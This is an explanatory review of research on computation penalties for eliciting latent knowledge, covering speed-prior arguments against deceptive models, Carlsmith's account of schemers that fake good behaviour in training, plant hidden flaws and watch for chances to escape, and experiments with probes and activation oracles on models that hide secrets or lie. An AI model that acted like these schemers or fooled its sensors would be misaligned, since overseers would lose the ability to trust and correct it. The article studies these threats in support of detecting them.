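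Christiano and colleagues proposed another way that the reporter's description could be short when the predictor is simple but the translation is long. The reporter could specify a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, instead of how to recognize one in terms of quarks. A search would then look for a translation that fits those facts and everything else people believe about diamonds. But the facts have to exclude human simulation, or the search may find that instead, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a short enough set of facts exists.

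### Many reporters with different penalties

Christiano and colleagues propose training many reporters and heeding any report of tampering, partly because nobody knows the right balance of penalties. They would train some reporters with noise inputs and a speed penalty, and others with a mix of penalties for computation time, complexity and working with many predictors, varying the balance between speed and complexity.

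The proposal would weight complexity and the reward for depending on the predictor equally. The gate comparison suggests that if the reward exceeded the penalty for the complexity needed to earn it, a simulator could improve its score by copying parts of the predictor, while a smaller reward would reduce the translator's advantage.

The architectures and data would also vary. Labelers would differ in the mistakes they made, and some labels would be produced with extreme care. The predictor would have no access to some of the data, so it couldn't determine with certainty what the evaluators could notice.

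One reporter's alarm can outweigh many reassurances because a reporter that does well in training and badly elsewhere is probably doing something like human simulation, and a human simulator wouldn't report tampering that people can't see. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with each other.

Having many reporters is more useful when their failures are more independent. If each of 20 reporters independently misses half of all hidden thefts, they all miss about one theft in a million. If they all use the same shortcut, they still miss half. But if each reporter independently raises a false alarm on 1% of safe plans, an owner who rejects a plan after any alarm will reject about 18% of safe plans.

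Christiano and colleagues thought this might work when the main difficulty is translating between two models of the world. They thought it would almost certainly fail for large enough models that carry out their own optimization.

Christiano and colleagues were also interested in combining all these penalties with imitative generalization, though they were less sure they could get it to work. They hoped that people told to play the penalized game would know which parts of the information are tricks and could stop using them. This requires the search to find strategies at least as good as those ordinary training finds, and they thought human judgment might give the search an advantage.

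The translation also has to save enough computation to justify its length. If the penalty counts one bit the same as 500 operations, a translation that adds 10^6 bits has to save 5 × 10^8 operations on an average question. It saves more than that compared with a simulator that needs 10^9 operations. But if a simulator with shortcuts needs only 5 × 10^7, the translation can't save enough, and the best information for the penalized game would contain no translation.

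## Speed arguments about deceptive models

The trade between bits and operations also determines whether an older argument for penalizing computation works. That argument is about a whole trained model, not just a reporter. It concerns a *deceptive model*, which behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so serves a different goal. For example, a model whose goal is to make paperclips might work out that training will change this goal unless it performs well for now. In training, its behavior looks the same as if it were simply doing the task. But it also has to reason about training, so a preference for speed should count against it.

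Before he and his colleagues proposed speed penalties for reporters, Paul Christiano had posed the open question of whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be deceptive. If a circuit uses a long chain of reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could hard-code the answer "yes". It would predict equally well and could never conclude "no". Christiano suspected that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception, but he saw that this would be hard to prove because the deceptive reasoning could be so thoroughly scrambled into the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could remove it.

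### Storing the objective or working it out

One researcher compared an honest program with two deceptive ones. All three plan equally well and know the same things about the world, so they differ only in the following ways.

| Program | What it stores | What it computes in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close stand-in for the training objective | A plan for the stand-in |
| Slow deceptive | A simple goal of its own | A long-term plan for its own goal, then what training rewards, then a plan for that |
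| Fast deceptive | Its own goal, the stand-in and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then a plan for the stand-in |

The honest program is slightly shorter and faster than the fast deceptive one. The slow deceptive program can be shorter than the honest one, because a simple goal may take far fewer bits than a description of what the trainers want. It avoids storing that description by working out, in every episode, what training rewards.

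In an invented example, the stand-in takes 10,000 bits, the slow deceptive program's goal and planning instructions take 1,100 bits, and working out what training rewards takes 10^7 operations. The honest program then has the lower total penalty as long as one bit counts for less than about 1,100 operations. The researcher expected storing a fact to carry a smaller penalty than rederiving it at most reasonable conversion rates between bits and operations.

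*Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that memory weakens this argument. A deceptive model that can keep information between episodes only has to work out the objective once. If looking it up afterwards takes 10^4 operations, the honest program scores better only when one bit of description is penalized less than about one operation. But the memory then holds the description that the deceptive program was supposed to leave out, so trainers who also penalize memory use could restore much of the honest program's advantage.

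Even if the argument works, it only covers deception. A fast program may pursue a poor stand-in for the objective without any hidden plan. One reader of Christiano's question gave human evolution as an example. People want things like tasty food and friends, which helped their ancestors have descendants, instead of calculating how to have the most descendants. They still want these things in environments where they no longer help. A small circuit built to do as well as humans would probably also pursue such subgoals directly. A speed preference removes the reasoning that connects actions to a distant goal, including reasoning about what the trainers really want.

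### Average and maximum computation

Trainers could penalize a model for the most computation it uses on any input or for the average over all inputs. Another researcher argued that penalizing the average is much better at discouraging deception, because under a penalty on the maximum, a model can scheme on easy tasks without increasing its penalty.

For example, suppose 1% of training tasks require 10^9 operations and the rest require 10^8. A deceptive model could spend an extra 10^7 operations reasoning about training only on the easy tasks. Its maximum would still be 10^9, the same as an honest model's. Its average would rise from 1.09 × 10^8 to about 1.19 × 10^8, so a penalty proportional to average computation would be about 9% higher for the deceptive model.

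In theory, trainers could use a speed penalty to avoid deceptive models by starting with a very small average computation budget and raising it slowly until they found a program that performed well. That program would be unlikely to have computation to spare for scheming. This assumes that the search covers a wide enough range of programs. If it includes a deceptive program but not the same program with the scheming removed, the deceptive program may still be the fastest one that performs well.

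A penalty on average computation also does little to discourage rare behavior. If the model schemes on only one task in a million, using 10^7 extra operations on each such task adds 10 operations to its average. But the model would still have to recognize those tasks, and a check that runs on every task could easily take more than 10 operations.

### How much scheming costs

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how much extra reasoning a "schemer" has to do. He uses the term for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and he separates the extra reasoning into three kinds. A schemer has to decide that performing well serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether it could now escape or take over, even though people may be setting traps for it. It may also undermine its overseers while still under their control, for example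 by putting hidden flaws in code, and then has to avoid being caught.

Carlsmith thinks the decision itself could be quite easy. Checking for a real opportunity seems harder to him, at least for models that are only somewhat better than humans and are constantly tested. Active sabotage is harder still, just as a spy on a secret project can pretend to be loyal by working like everyone else but needs a cover story to wreck the equipment. A schemer can avoid this difficulty by doing nothing suspicious until it escapes, but its honest work in the meantime may help people prevent the escape.

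For a rough comparison, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can do fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the schemer needs at least ten steps to decide to perform well, and can't start the task until then, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. Its simpler goal might save 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably uses a larger share of the model's resources than the simpler goal saves.

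He calls the calculation hazy, and it depends heavily on the total number of steps being small. A model that writes 1,000 words of reasoning before it answers runs through its layers at least 1,000 times, for a total of up to 10^7 steps. If it decides once and keeps the conclusion, ten steps are only 0.0001% of that total, the same percentage as the saving in parameters. A network that can decide and work on the task in parallel might lose even less time.

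Carlsmith also doubts that training is sensitive to differences this small. Other factors could easily outweigh them, such as how early the trainers stop or how much room they give the model to write out its reasoning. Any difference in speed would be enough if training always picked the faster of two otherwise equal models, but real training isn't that exact.

Trainers could make the margin larger by putting models under time pressure or setting traps that take more thought to detect. Carlsmith warns that this must not make the models much less competitive, and that some of these measures come close to just using less capable models. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Evan Hubinger describes a pattern called *double descent*. As networks get larger, their performance on new data first improves, then worsens until about the smallest size that fits the training data perfectly, then improves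 again. If size is a good measure of speed, the fastest network that fits the training data will be among the worst at handling new data.

Hubinger himself replies that trainers could penalize the number of layers instead, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. A reader added that double descent experiments usually change the width, which leaves the number of sequential steps the same. The evidence therefore counts more against penalties on total computation than against penalties on depth. Carlsmith also reports the researcher Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit their training data perfectly anyway.

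### When the fastest program is a search

Hubinger answered Christiano's open question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He objected that a fast program might search for another program that does the task instead of doing the task directly, and the preference for speed need not extend to the program it finds.

Machine learning is an example. The fastest general way to classify an image using a set of labeled examples may be to train a small model on them and run it. A lookup table would be faster for a few such problems, but the table grows with each new problem, while a learning algorithm takes about the same time per problem.

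Hubinger's construction goes like this:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that does well enough on average searches for a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it.
2. Assume that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Merge the tasks into one large task. Each episode begins in one of the original tasks and stays there, with the same actions and rewards as before.
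4. Doing well enough on the merged task is the same requirement as doing well enough on average across the set, so the same circuit is still the smallest.
5. That circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever the bad task comes up.

One reader pointed out that the merging works for any property, not only deception, and doesn't depend on the circuit searching. The merging shows only that a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can be turned into a minimal circuit for one task. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, but said that the assumptions are plausible because of the story about searching. The strength of the argument therefore depends on its first two steps.

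The second step depends on the difference between a fast search and a search that finds a fast program. Suppose a 20-bit program solves a problem in 10^6 operations and a 40-bit program solves it in 10^4. Trying every program of up to 20 bits for 10^6 operations each takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. Trying every program of up to 40 bits takes about 10,000 times as many, even if each runs for only 10^4. The faster search therefore finds the shorter, slower program. Running that program once accounts for about one two-millionth of the search's total computation, so a penalty on the total hardly penalizes the program's own running time.

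Hubinger worries about short programs because a powerful planner with a very simple goal can have a short description. Few simple goals match what the trainers want, and a planner with almost any other goal may have a reason to perform well until it can act freely.

The first step drew a different objection, which was that if a search always ends in the same policy, a faster program would contain that policy and skip the search. With several tasks, it could check which one it faced and run the right policy. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are far too many such functions to store the answers, and it is hard to see what would be faster than a procedure that keeps moving downhill. The objector accepted that a table of stored answers would fail but still expected the fastest program to be a collection of good rules of thumb rather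 than something that learns. That seems plausible when the tasks are similar and known in advance, but less so when each one contains new information that the program has to learn from.

Another reader suggested that a minimal circuit could be dangerous without any search. If the task is to predict an opponent's moves in a game, even the smallest accurate circuit may have to contain a model of the opponent. An opponent who knew that later games would be different could play the training games as a less dangerous player would. The circuit would then predict the training games well but mislead its owners in the later games.

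### What an inner search prefers

Whether an inner search gives speed less weight than the trainers do depends on what the trainers penalize. A search that tries every program of up to K bits for t operations each takes about 2^K × t operations. If trainers penalize only time, the fastest search will find the program with the smallest K + log t, which is the formula of the speed prior that Filan and colleagues studied. That search gives program length much more weight than speed, even though the trainers penalized only time.

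Christiano worked through a case in which the trainers already use that formula, and handing the work to a search increases the preference for speed instead. A 1,000-bit program written out in full has a penalty of 1,000 bits. If a local search, which improves a program by small changes, can fill in those bits in 2^500 steps, its penalty is only about 500 bits plus the length of its own short description, so the search gets the lower penalty. Within the search, each bit of the program adds only half a bit to the penalty, while doubling the program's running time still adds a whole bit. Doubling the running time is therefore penalized as much as adding two bits to the program, rather than one. The case is theoretical, since no computer could run 2^500 steps.

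Abram Demski's *exorcizing the speed prior* argues that, under the speed prior, a program that searches for an answer is never more likely than one that just contains it. A brute-force search for an n-bit answer takes about 2^n steps, which adds n bits to the penalty, as much as writing the answer down. A smarter search would need built-in knowledge, and the argument relies on Demski's assumption that this knowledge takes as many bits as it saves.

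Demski calls this argument "very fake", and a reader gave a counterexample to the assumption. Solving linear equations by trying every combination takes exponential time in the number of unknowns, but the standard method of eliminating unknowns one at a time is much faster. With 10,000 yes-or-no unknowns, writing down the answer takes 10,000 bits. Elimination takes roughly 10^12 steps, which the formula counts as about 40 bits, and the description of the method adds a number of bits that doesn't depend on how many unknowns there are. So the formula can favor a clever search over a stored answer. Christiano's local search is another example.

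### Making the inner search prefer speed

In 2022, a researcher working with Hubinger looked for a fixed point, meaning a preference under which the best search uses the same preference for the programs it finds. The researcher reported that roughly none of the attempts worked. A toy model that ran many programs in parallel showed no sign of a fixed point. A tiny change in the preference used to choose the search could make a completely different search win.

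One attempt did extend the preference for small circuits to subtasks, by banning circuits from using any gate's output more than once. Subtasks then can't share gates, so the smallest circuit for the whole task has to contain the smallest circuit for each subtask. But the circuit also has to recompute a value each time the value is used, which even a circuit for adding two binary digits would normally avoid. The researcher thought this would probably prevent circuits from generalizing.

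Another attempt gave the model a tool for testing candidate programs and counted only a fraction of the time the tool used, so that the program the model finally used would make up more of the total time counted. In the example above, the testing time would have to be divided by about two million before running the 20-bit program counted as much as the search. A reduction that large would give the model a strong incentive to disguise other work as tests. The time spent generating candidates could also still outweigh everything else.

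The researcher also considered letting the model either answer a question or write a program to answer it, and applying the speed penalty only to the last program in the chain. A model that saw the question could solve it without penalty and write a program that printed the answer, but a model that didn't see the question couldn't tailor its program to it.

A separate proposal from the same year was to measure how long the final program ran. Trainers would pause, retrain copies of the model with less and less time, and look for the point at which a copy reverted to the last candidate it had rejected. Any time beyond that point would be the final program's running time, which they could penalize directly. If the final program ran for 10^6 steps, this would take up to about 21 extra training runs every time they computed the loss. The proposer offered it only as evidence that a solution might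 exist in principle, and noted that a deceptive program could fake its apparent starting point.

Any such method may also be limited in how well it can work. The same proposer argued that, under an unproven conjecture, private-key encryption would be impossible if training could quickly find the smallest circuit for every task. A practical method would probably find circuits that are small but not always the smallest, which leaves room for some extra reasoning.

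### What carries over to reporters

A deceptive model contains the honest computation and adds to it. If the task takes t_task operations and the reasoning about training takes t_scheme, then

t_task < t_task + t_scheme,

however large the task is. Removing the scheming leaves a faster model that does equally well in training. Removing the human inference from a human simulator leaves only a program that copies out the footage. The simulator doesn't contain a translation, so honesty is not what remains after trimming it.

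The speed arguments about deceptive models and about reporters therefore fail in different ways as systems grow. If a deceptive model's reasoning about training always takes about the same number of steps, it becomes a smaller share of a larger model's computation, and the penalty may become too weak to matter. But the penalty never favors the deceptive model over an honest one in a direct comparison. For reporters, the penalty switches from favoring honest ones to favoring dishonest ones once the predictor is large enough.

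A reader described a diamond-guarding system that learns to fool its cameras and couldn't think of a speed preference that would rule this out. The researcher who compared the three programs agreed that the speed argument didn't apply, because the system isn't secretly pursuing another goal. It does what training rewarded, as a human simulator does.

The speed argument does apply to a reporter that translates honestly in training while planning to lie later. Such a reporter is slower than a plain translator, so a speed penalty disfavors it. But if the simulator is faster than both, the penalty selects the simulator.

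Inner searches cause the same problem for reporters as for other models. A reporter might build its method of answering from parts it already has, with a simulator taking 20 bits to assemble and a translator taking 30. With the smallest predictor in the invented example, the simulator needs 10^9 operations per answer and the translator only 10^7. But finding the simulator means trying about 2^20 candidates for 10^9 operations each, or roughly 10^15 operations in total, while finding the translator means trying about 2^30 candidates for 10^7 operations each, or roughly 10^16. The fastest search therefore finds the simulator, even though the translator would do better under the trainers' penalty in a direct comparison.

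This is less of a threat if the reporter works with one fixed predictor, because training can find the translation once and build it into the reporter. The objection that a fast program would skip the search is strongest in this case. A search is more plausible if the predictor's representations change between episodes, so that the reporter has to work out a new translation each time.

Christiano found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but didn't think it should scare people away from speed penalties. By then he was thinking about honest answers, and he hoped human evaluators would learn why a speed-limited search is safer. When they couldn't check an answer, they would rate it higher if it came from such a search, so training would reward the model for using the same precaution internally. He said it was totally unclear whether this could work at every level. The approach also requires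 evaluators to know how the model found its answer, but a human simulator would describe whatever search they expected.

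## Measuring and penalizing computation in real networks

A speed penalty has no effect on a standard neural network, which runs the same layers for every question. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell note in *PonderNet* (2021) that such a network's computation grows with the size of its input but not with the difficulty of the problem. Trainers therefore need a reporter whose computation can vary, or one small enough that its size imposes the limit.

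### Networks that learn when to stop

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit to a network that runs the same layers repeatedly. After each step, the unit produces a score between 0 and 1. The network stops at step N, when the scores add up to at least 0.99. Its answer is an average over all the steps, weighted by their scores, and the last step gets the remaining weight, R. For each input, training minimizes

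total = answer loss + τ × (N + R).

This is the penalty Christiano and colleagues proposed, with τ and steps instead of λ and seconds. N is a whole number, so a small change in the parameters usually leaves it the same. But R changes smoothly, so training can lower it by raising the early scores until the network stops a step sooner.

In one test, the network had to tell whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Without the halting unit, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the unit, the average error was below 5% when the time penalty τ was 0.03 or less. But the results were quite sensitive to τ, and at low values the networks that solved the task took widely varying numbers of steps. These runs suggest a weak penalty may leave a slow reporter in place even when a faster one is just as accurate.

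Graves also found that networks could get around a penalty on the expected number of steps. Suppose a network gives step 1 a weight of 0.98 and step 50 a weight of 0.02. The expected number of steps is about 2, though the network runs all 50. If its outputs at step 50 are large enough, they still almost entirely determine the answer. A human simulator could likewise run a long inference and be penalized as if it were short, so the penalty has to count the steps the network actually runs.

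PonderNet treats each score as the probability of stopping at that step if the network hasn't stopped already. If λ_n is the score at step n, the probability of stopping there is

p_n = λ_n × (1 − λ_1) × ... × (1 − λ_(n−1)).

Training then minimizes

total = Σ p_n × (answer loss at step n) + β × KL(p ‖ g).

Here, g is the distribution that results from stopping with the same probability, λ_p, at every step, and KL measures how far p is from g. If λ_p is 0.1, g has an average of 10 steps. For a network that always stops at one particular step, each further step adds about 0.105 × β to the total, as a speed penalty would. But the KL term is lowest, at zero, for a network that stops with probability 0.1 at every step, which takes 10 steps on average. The KL term therefore doesn't purely favor speed. Banino and colleagues intended this because they doubted that minimizing the number of steps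 was a good objective.

In practice, the network still saved time. With λ_p at 0.1, it converged to about 3 steps for the odd-or-even task. When the researchers trained it on short lists and tested it on longer ones, it used about 5 steps and was almost always right. A reporter with this ability could compute for longer on a hard question than it did in training. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, using a small controller that stops the computation once the model is confident enough or the budget runs out.

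### Depth, size and elapsed time

Trainers can also put answering heads on the reporter's own layers and penalize answers from later layers more heavily. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) does this with Graves's halting scores. Its penalty is τ times the sum of the remainder and the number of blocks of layers the network evaluates.

Another approach is to charge for every connection in the network that isn't zero:

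total = answer loss + α × (number of nonzero weights).

The number of nonzero weights changes in jumps, so trainers usually have to minimize a smoother quantity, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values. Penalizing weights this way is similar to using the circuit prior, which penalizes each gate in a circuit.

Computation is simpler to penalize in language models that write out their reasoning, because trainers can penalize the reasoning's length and therefore the number of times the network runs.

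| Method | What it limits | Can the amount differ between questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned halting | Number of steps | Yes |
| Early exits | Depth | Yes |
| Sparse weights | Size, and operations per run | No |
| Charge for written reasoning | Number of runs | Yes |
| Linear probe | Operations, depth and size | No |

The theoretical argument counts operations per question, while learned halting penalizes steps. The two match well if every step takes the same number of operations, but trainers choose that number when they build the reporter. A translator that has to read a larger predictor might need a wider network but no more steps. Its penalty would then stay the same even though it used more operations, which helps it against the large-predictor counterexample. A wider network helps the human simulator less if its inference has to happen in sequence.

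Elapsed time is a poor substitute for any of these. When a processor answers 100 questions together, the quick ones may take as long as the slowest. Ordinary hardware also takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so a sparse network may be no faster than a dense one.

### Probes as reporters with a hard limit

A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. For a state of 4,096 numbers, that takes 4,096 multiplications. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word fragment, about two million times as many. A probe does too little computation to carry out a human's inference itself, but it can read off the conclusion a human would reach if the predictor has already computed it, as a language model trained on human writing may often have.

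Mallen and colleagues built models in which the true answer and a false one compete in this way. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one data set, the question was whether a review was positive, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the review contained any of 2,000 listed positive words. They then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In Alice's prompts, the model's output matches the truth, so a probe could learn to read either one.

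The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's labels (0.53) and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts (0.87).

These results show that honest reporting can take very little computation, at least in models whose concepts are close to ours. They don't show that limiting the probes' computation made them honest. Probes of exactly the same size copied the model's false output on some later layers, so the difference came from the layer.

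The researchers' rule for choosing a layer works like a mild charge for the predictor's computation. It picks the earliest layer l for which

score(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best score − 0.5),

with all the scores taken from questions like those in training. If the best layer scores 0.90, any layer that scores at least 0.88 qualifies, and the earliest one wins. Accuracy comes first, and earliness decides between layers that are nearly as good.

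They also tried a consistency check, which requires a probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to one. Probes trained this way rarely copied the false output, but they closed only 54% of the gap because they were less accurate to begin with.

More capable models gave better results, contrary to what the large-predictor counterexample would suggest. But the largest model had only about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all had learned from human text. The way the researchers added Bob's errors may also matter. When they retrained all of a model's weights, the best probe closed 69% of the gap, compared with 76% when they trained only a small add-on. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) warns more generally that interpretability results on specially trained models depend strongly on the training method.

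### Reporters as large as the predictor

The closest thing to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined is an *activation oracle*, a language model that takes another model's internal state as input and answers questions about it in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained several on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying text and predicting the words near the point where a state was saved. The training rewarded correct answers but did not penalize computation.

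Such a reporter uses far more computation than a probe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle that shares all its weights with the model it reads, apart from a small add-on to each. It therefore uses about as much computation per word as that model, whereas Christiano's example of a practical translator used 0.1% as much. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a 27-billion-parameter oracle that reads every layer of the model it examines.

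The extra computation helps with some questions. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. On models of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

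For narrow questions, an activation oracle may offer no advantage over a simple linear probe. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles further on specific tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models that lied about hidden goals. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the oracle caught between 13% and 99% of seven models' lies but only 18 of the eighth's 282. The researchers used probes for the rest of their work, partly because oracles take far more computation to run.

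A large reporter can also use its computation to avoid translating. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read internal states by asking them for simple facts, such as a country's currency. The best of these methods averaged 64% correct with one language model and 61% with another. The same language models scored 64% and 68% when they saw only the original text. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the internal state, and a model that answered from the reconstruction did about as well on most of the tasks.

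A reporter can recover the observations and reason from them with its own knowledge. This is the closest thing in real networks to human simulation, although the reporter uses what it knows rather than what a person would believe. Like human simulation, it gives the wrong answer when the predictor knows something different. A tight limit on computation would rule out this shortcut, because a linear probe has no room to store facts such as the world's currencies. A penalty on steps would not rule it out in a standard oracle, which runs the same layers whether it translates or reconstructs.

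More computation sometimes makes an oracle's answers more reliable. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read the model's state at one word fragment and 2.10 when it read the last 50. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right. Fewer than one in five questions still had an answer under this rule. A strong speed penalty would discourage both the extra reading and the repetition.

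Other failures have little to do with computation. For *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the internal states of models that were hiding a word, expecting the oracles to become specialists. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. Oracles trained on models with different secrets scored 71%. Linear probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information was present but not reported, and making the oracles faster or slower would not obviously change that.

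### Longer reasoning and honesty

Several recent experiments test whether language models become more honest when they reason for longer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. The models either chose at once or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Without reasoning, they favored honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, a model designed to reason.

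The arguments in the reasoning don't seem to explain the whole effect. When another model read the reasoning without the final decision, it recognized 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but did no better than chance on those that ended in deception. Rewording the dilemma also often reversed the deceptive choices. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing more text moves a model away from these unstable answers. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

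*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) points in the opposite direction. Taylor and Bergen had 18 models play simple games and send the other player a message about their move. Models that did better on reasoning tests tended to misstate their moves more often. This correlation is between different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model reasons for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that longer reasoning can make models less accurate on some tasks, though not on standard arithmetic.

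These studies bear only indirectly on reporters. A model that recommends taking credit for a colleague's work is choosing between two options, neither of which requires it to translate anything. The researchers also varied the reasoning of existing models or compared finished models, whereas a speed penalty is supposed to change which reporter training produces. At most, the results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that penalizing written reasoning could make a language-model reporter less honest for reasons the theory leaves out.

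### A small test of the claim

There appears to be no published experiment in which anyone trained a reporter under an explicit computation penalty and checked whether it became more honest. The reviews that Mallen and colleagues used would be enough for a small one. The word-list rule can stand in for a human's mistaken belief, and an ordinary language model that has never learned the rule can be the predictor:

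1. Run the model on the reviews and save its internal state at every word, from a middle layer.
2. Build a small reporter with Graves's halting unit that reads the state at one word per step, in any order.
3. Train some reporters to give the true sentiment of every review and others to give the word-list answer for every review. Raise τ until their accuracy falls, and record the fewest steps that each task needs.
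4. Train new reporters only on reviews for which the two answers agree, with τ at zero and at several higher values. Use 20 random starting points for each value, as Graves did.
5. Test these reporters on reviews for which the answers differ, and count how often they give the true sentiment.

The third step measures how long translation and imitation take, rather than assuming that they differ. If the model stores its conclusion at the end of the review, a translator might need only one step of computation, while an imitator may have to check every word. In that case, the theory predicts that a higher τ will make the reporters in the fifth step more truthful. The runs with τ at zero test whether the reporters are truthful without any penalty, which could happen if the true sentiment is easier to learn.

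The researchers should also try to make the penalty backfire. They could use an early layer, where the model hasn't yet put its conclusion in one place, and a mistaken rule that depends only on the first word. Imitating the rule would then take one step and translating the model's conclusion would take several, so a higher τ should make the reporters less truthful. If τ made no difference in either version, training would be too insensitive to computation for the theoretical argument to matter at this scale.

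Repeating the third step with larger models would address the dispute about large predictors. Larger models have longer internal states, so the researchers would need to count operations as well as steps. If translation's operation count grew faster than imitation's, the researchers could estimate the model size at which the penalty would start to favor the human simulator.
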